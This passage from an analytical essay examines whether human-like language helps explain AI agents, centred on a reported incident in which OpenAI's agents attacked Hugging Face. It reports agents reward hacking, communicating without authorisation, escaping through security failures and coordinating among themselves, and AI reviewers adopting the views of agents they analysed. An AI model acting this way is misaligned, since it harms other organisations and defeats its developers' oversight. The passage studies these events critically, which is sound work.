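Goedecke bases his case for prediction on the agents' behavior. Some took on work that benefited only other agents, some planned while others carried out the plans, and some argued or refused to cooperate. He thinks anyone who regards agents as broadly human-like can explain all of this without a new theory. But people both cooperate and refuse, so "they are like people" fits either outcome, and no one could have used it to predict which agents would do what.

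He also cites a 2009 essay as arguably foreseeing self-sacrificing AI agents, and sceptics who were still mocking the idea of working agents in April 2025. He concedes that the sceptics' mistake was partly about what AI would be able to do, rather than how human it would be. A fair comparison would also count the failed predictions that treated AI as human. Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* mentions a possible example, in which people were surprised that the agents did something anyone with a conscience would have balked at. Their surprise suggests that thinking of the agents as human had led to the wrong expectation.

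Seth's comparison with water does not settle what caused the agents' attack. Water never climbs a ridge to reach a lower valley on the other side, but the program that learned to take a worthless key because it opened a door did something similar, and it too ran on ordinary code. No programmer wrote a line telling the agents to attack anyone, so Seth would need to explain what in the training or the test led them to do it.

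Critics reject most of Patel's vocabulary, but their own explanations still use some words that imply a goal. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, prefers the explanation in OpenAI's own report, which cites "reward hacking" (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend), extreme persistence on difficult tasks, and unauthorised communication. This explanation rightly leaves out excitement and death, but to persist is to keep pursuing something. Catalini similarly describes agents as "solving the problem".

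That leaves a narrower disagreement about which goals the agents had and where those goals came from. Rao thinks the agents clearly made plans and to some extent organised themselves, but that nobody has shown they invented a final goal of their own. To study how they organised themselves, he proposes that researchers repair the security failures, then give many agents difficult tasks and a safe place to leave notes for each other. If the agents organised themselves again, poor security would explain how they got out but not why they worked together. Researchers could also describe the other agents as competitors, or remove social words like "peer" from the notes, and see whether the agents still helped each other.

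Responsibility depends on facts other than whether the agents wanted anything. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that it missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These failures count against OpenAI either way. Goedecke makes the point by imagining that a group of overenthusiastic interns had attacked Hugging Face. Nobody would need to show that interns lack minds in order to blame OpenAI. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* similarly argues that AI companies can be responsible for models they do not fully control.

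Critics are still right that companies could use such language as an excuse. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel says the "rogue" framing amounts to "it's not us to blame, it's the model". But it can also be unclear who is to blame when nobody mentions what machines want. Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford on a "shell game" in which nobody can tell which person or company is responsible, whether the designer, the deployer, the business customer or the user.

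### Whether the wording changes anyone's mind

Many critics assume that human-like wording changes what readers believe about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 815 people in the United States in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. For most participants, the articles were about either language models or recommendation systems, and came in two versions, one with human-like wording and one without. The human-like version said, for example, that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

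The researchers compared how far each version changed people's answers, using Bayes factors:

Bayes factor = P(answers, if the text has an effect) / P(answers, if it has none)

A factor of 10 means that the answers are ten times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none, and a factor of 1/10 means the reverse. When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, they found weak evidence of an effect on one measure, which concerned whether AI will be as good as human teachers.

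The other 97 of the 815 participants read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Their opinion of AI's effect on society became much more negative (Bayes factor of about 147,000), and they lost some confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37). So a single reading session can change people's minds, and a text's claims seem to matter more than whether it describes AI with verbs normally used for people.

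The result is less reassuring about blame. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms, and the wording had little or no effect on the rankings. But the catastrophic warnings did not noticeably change the rankings of users or developers either, so these rankings may be hard to change. Rankings also can't show a shift in how much blame each party gets if the order stays the same.

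*Blaming the Machine* uses percentages, which can show such a shift. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), mock jurors divided the blame for a harm between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system itself. They then divided it again without the AI system. For a leaked manuscript, three of them first gave 10% to the victim, 35% to the user, 40% to the company and 15% to the AI. If the AI's whole share then goes to the company, the company gets 55%. If jurors instead spread it in proportion to the other shares, the company gets

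40 / (10 + 35 + 40) ≈ 47%

and the other 8 percentage points fall on the user and the victim. The researchers call this "blame leakage", though they do not insist that the company should take all of the AI's share. In every version of this example the company ranks first, so a study that collected only rankings would miss the difference.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants tended to hold developers causally responsible for harm even when they gave the AI a leading part. Adding a developer to the story reduced the ratings for the human user but hardly affected those for the AI. These comparisons did not vary the wording used for the AI's actions, only who could be blamed, so they do not show that saying "it wanted to" excuses anyone.

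Trust also seems hard to change through wording. Inie and Druga (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, gave 954 people descriptions of invented AI products in either human-like or plain language. Overall, the human-like descriptions made people no more likely to trust a product. The combination of product type and type of human-like language appeared to matter more.

None of this rules out an effect from Patel's essay, which was far more dramatic than the articles in Hou and colleagues' experiment. Roberts, who has no background in technology, finished it believing the agents were sentient. He changed his mind after watching a talk by Seth and reading other experts. His experience is one anecdote, and the essay's story may have influenced him as much as its verbs. An experiment could separate the two by giving people the same story with the names, deaths and excitement removed.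 Hou and colleagues note that their experiment could not detect effects that build up over months of reading.

### Why some human terms may be useful

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic give a reason to expect that human psychology will sometimes be a good guide to how models behave. Training pushes a model to act like a character with human-like traits, and models form rich internal representations of abstract concepts, so a model might naturally develop machinery that imitates parts of human psychology. If it did, a researcher who knows that desperate people cut corners would have reason to check whether a coding agent cheats after repeated failures.

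Constellationism's critical post *The Method Actor That Isn't* argues that Anthropic creates a double bind by treating human psychology as essential for understanding its models and then warning people not to be naive about the emotions the models express. The two pieces of advice are compatible if people use the human terms to generate hypotheses. An economist can call a market nervous and expect larger price swings without thinking the market feels anything.

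The hypotheses may be wrong, though, and some human terms may prove useful while others fail. The "pain" direction failed, since models steered with it chose free relief less often than models without it. Anthropic's argument is a reason to try a word like "desperate", but researchers need tests to justify keeping it.

Human terms can also affect the evidence. METR's investigators had too many transcripts to read, so they gave much of the work to AI agents. Rao reports that the investigators warned that these agents often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were analysing. Some of the most striking anecdotes, as reported to the investigators, may therefore have made the agents under study seem more impressive or better coordinated than they were.

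### Predictions made in advance

Goedecke and his critics could test their claims about prediction by having forecasters predict an agent's behaviour before a set of runs and scoring the forecasts afterwards. Two groups would get the same information about the agent, including its instructions, what is known of its training, and records of earlier runs. The first group would have to explain its forecasts in terms of what the agent wants and believes, while the second could mention only training, instructions and past behaviour. A third group would see only how often each kind of behaviour had occurred before, and comparing its scores with the others' would show whether either vocabulary improved the forecasts.

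The researchers should assign people to the first two groups at random and have them swap vocabularies halfway through, so that one side doesn't win just by having better forecasters. Each group would also have to make specific claims. If a group says the agent "wants to pass the test", it would have to say what the agent will do when passing no longer matters.

For example, an agent might learn halfway through a task that nobody will count its score. The first group thinks that it wants a high score, and gives a 20% chance that it will keep trying to pass. The second thinks that training has made it persist regardless, and gives 70%. A standard way to score such forecasts is

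score = (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the agent keeps trying and 0 if it stops, and lower scores are better. If the agent keeps trying in 80 runs out of 100, the first group's average score is 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.52. The second group scores 0.17, while a group that always said 50% would score 0.25.

One such question would show only that the first group had chosen the wrong motive. Scores over hundreds of questions about different agents would show whether thinking in terms of motives helps people predict an agent's behavior, and for which systems. Defenders and critics of human-like language should choose the questions together, including many on which they expect to disagree.

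### Rules for writing about motives

In September 2026 the Associated Press warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", as Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) reports. The agency treats wanting and feeling alike, although many philosophers think that a system could want something without feeling anything. Whether or not they are right, journalists can follow the agency's practical advice to explain what a system does and how well, who built it, and whom it could affect.

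Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, would rather read about such incidents in the dry style of an air-crash report. A dry report can still discuss motives, as Wijk and colleagues' mostly dry report does when it describes what motivated the attack. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits. The term is clumsy, but it covers both the system's goals and people's control over it.

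The sentence "the chess program is trying to protect its king" doesn't need rewriting, because few readers will take it to mean that the program has a mind. The following rules are for cases where readers might.

- Describe the behaviour before interpreting it.
  Before: "The agent sacrificed itself for its comrades."
  After: "The agent spent the rest of its budget on an experiment that could help only other agents."

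- Claim no more than the observations support.
  Before: "The assistant wanted to make me laugh."
  After: "The assistant added a pun that I hadn't asked for."

- If you do ascribe a motive, say what it predicts.
  Before: "The assistant loves to joke."
  After: "The assistant seems to want to amuse people, so I expect it to try a different joke if this one falls flat."

- Present a system's words as words, because a chain of thought can misstate what caused an action.
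  Before: "The agent decided that its sacrifice was worth it."
  After: "The agent's log included the words 'Sacrifice rational.'"

- Mention a feeling only if you have evidence of a feeling.
  Before: "The agents were giddy with excitement."
  After: "The agents wrote some of their messages in capital letters."

- Name the people whose decisions mattered.
  Before: "OpenAI's model went rogue."
  After: "OpenAI's agents attacked another company after OpenAI had failed to act on several warning signs."

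- Say where a habit came from if you know.
  Before: "ChatGPT became obsessed with goblins."
  After: "OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a reward that tended to favour answers mentioning goblins, and it then mentioned them more often."

- Be as careful in denying a motive as in ascribing one.
  Before: "It can't want anything, because it only predicts text."
  After: "Nobody has yet tested whether it suits its jokes to the user or just makes puns out of habit."
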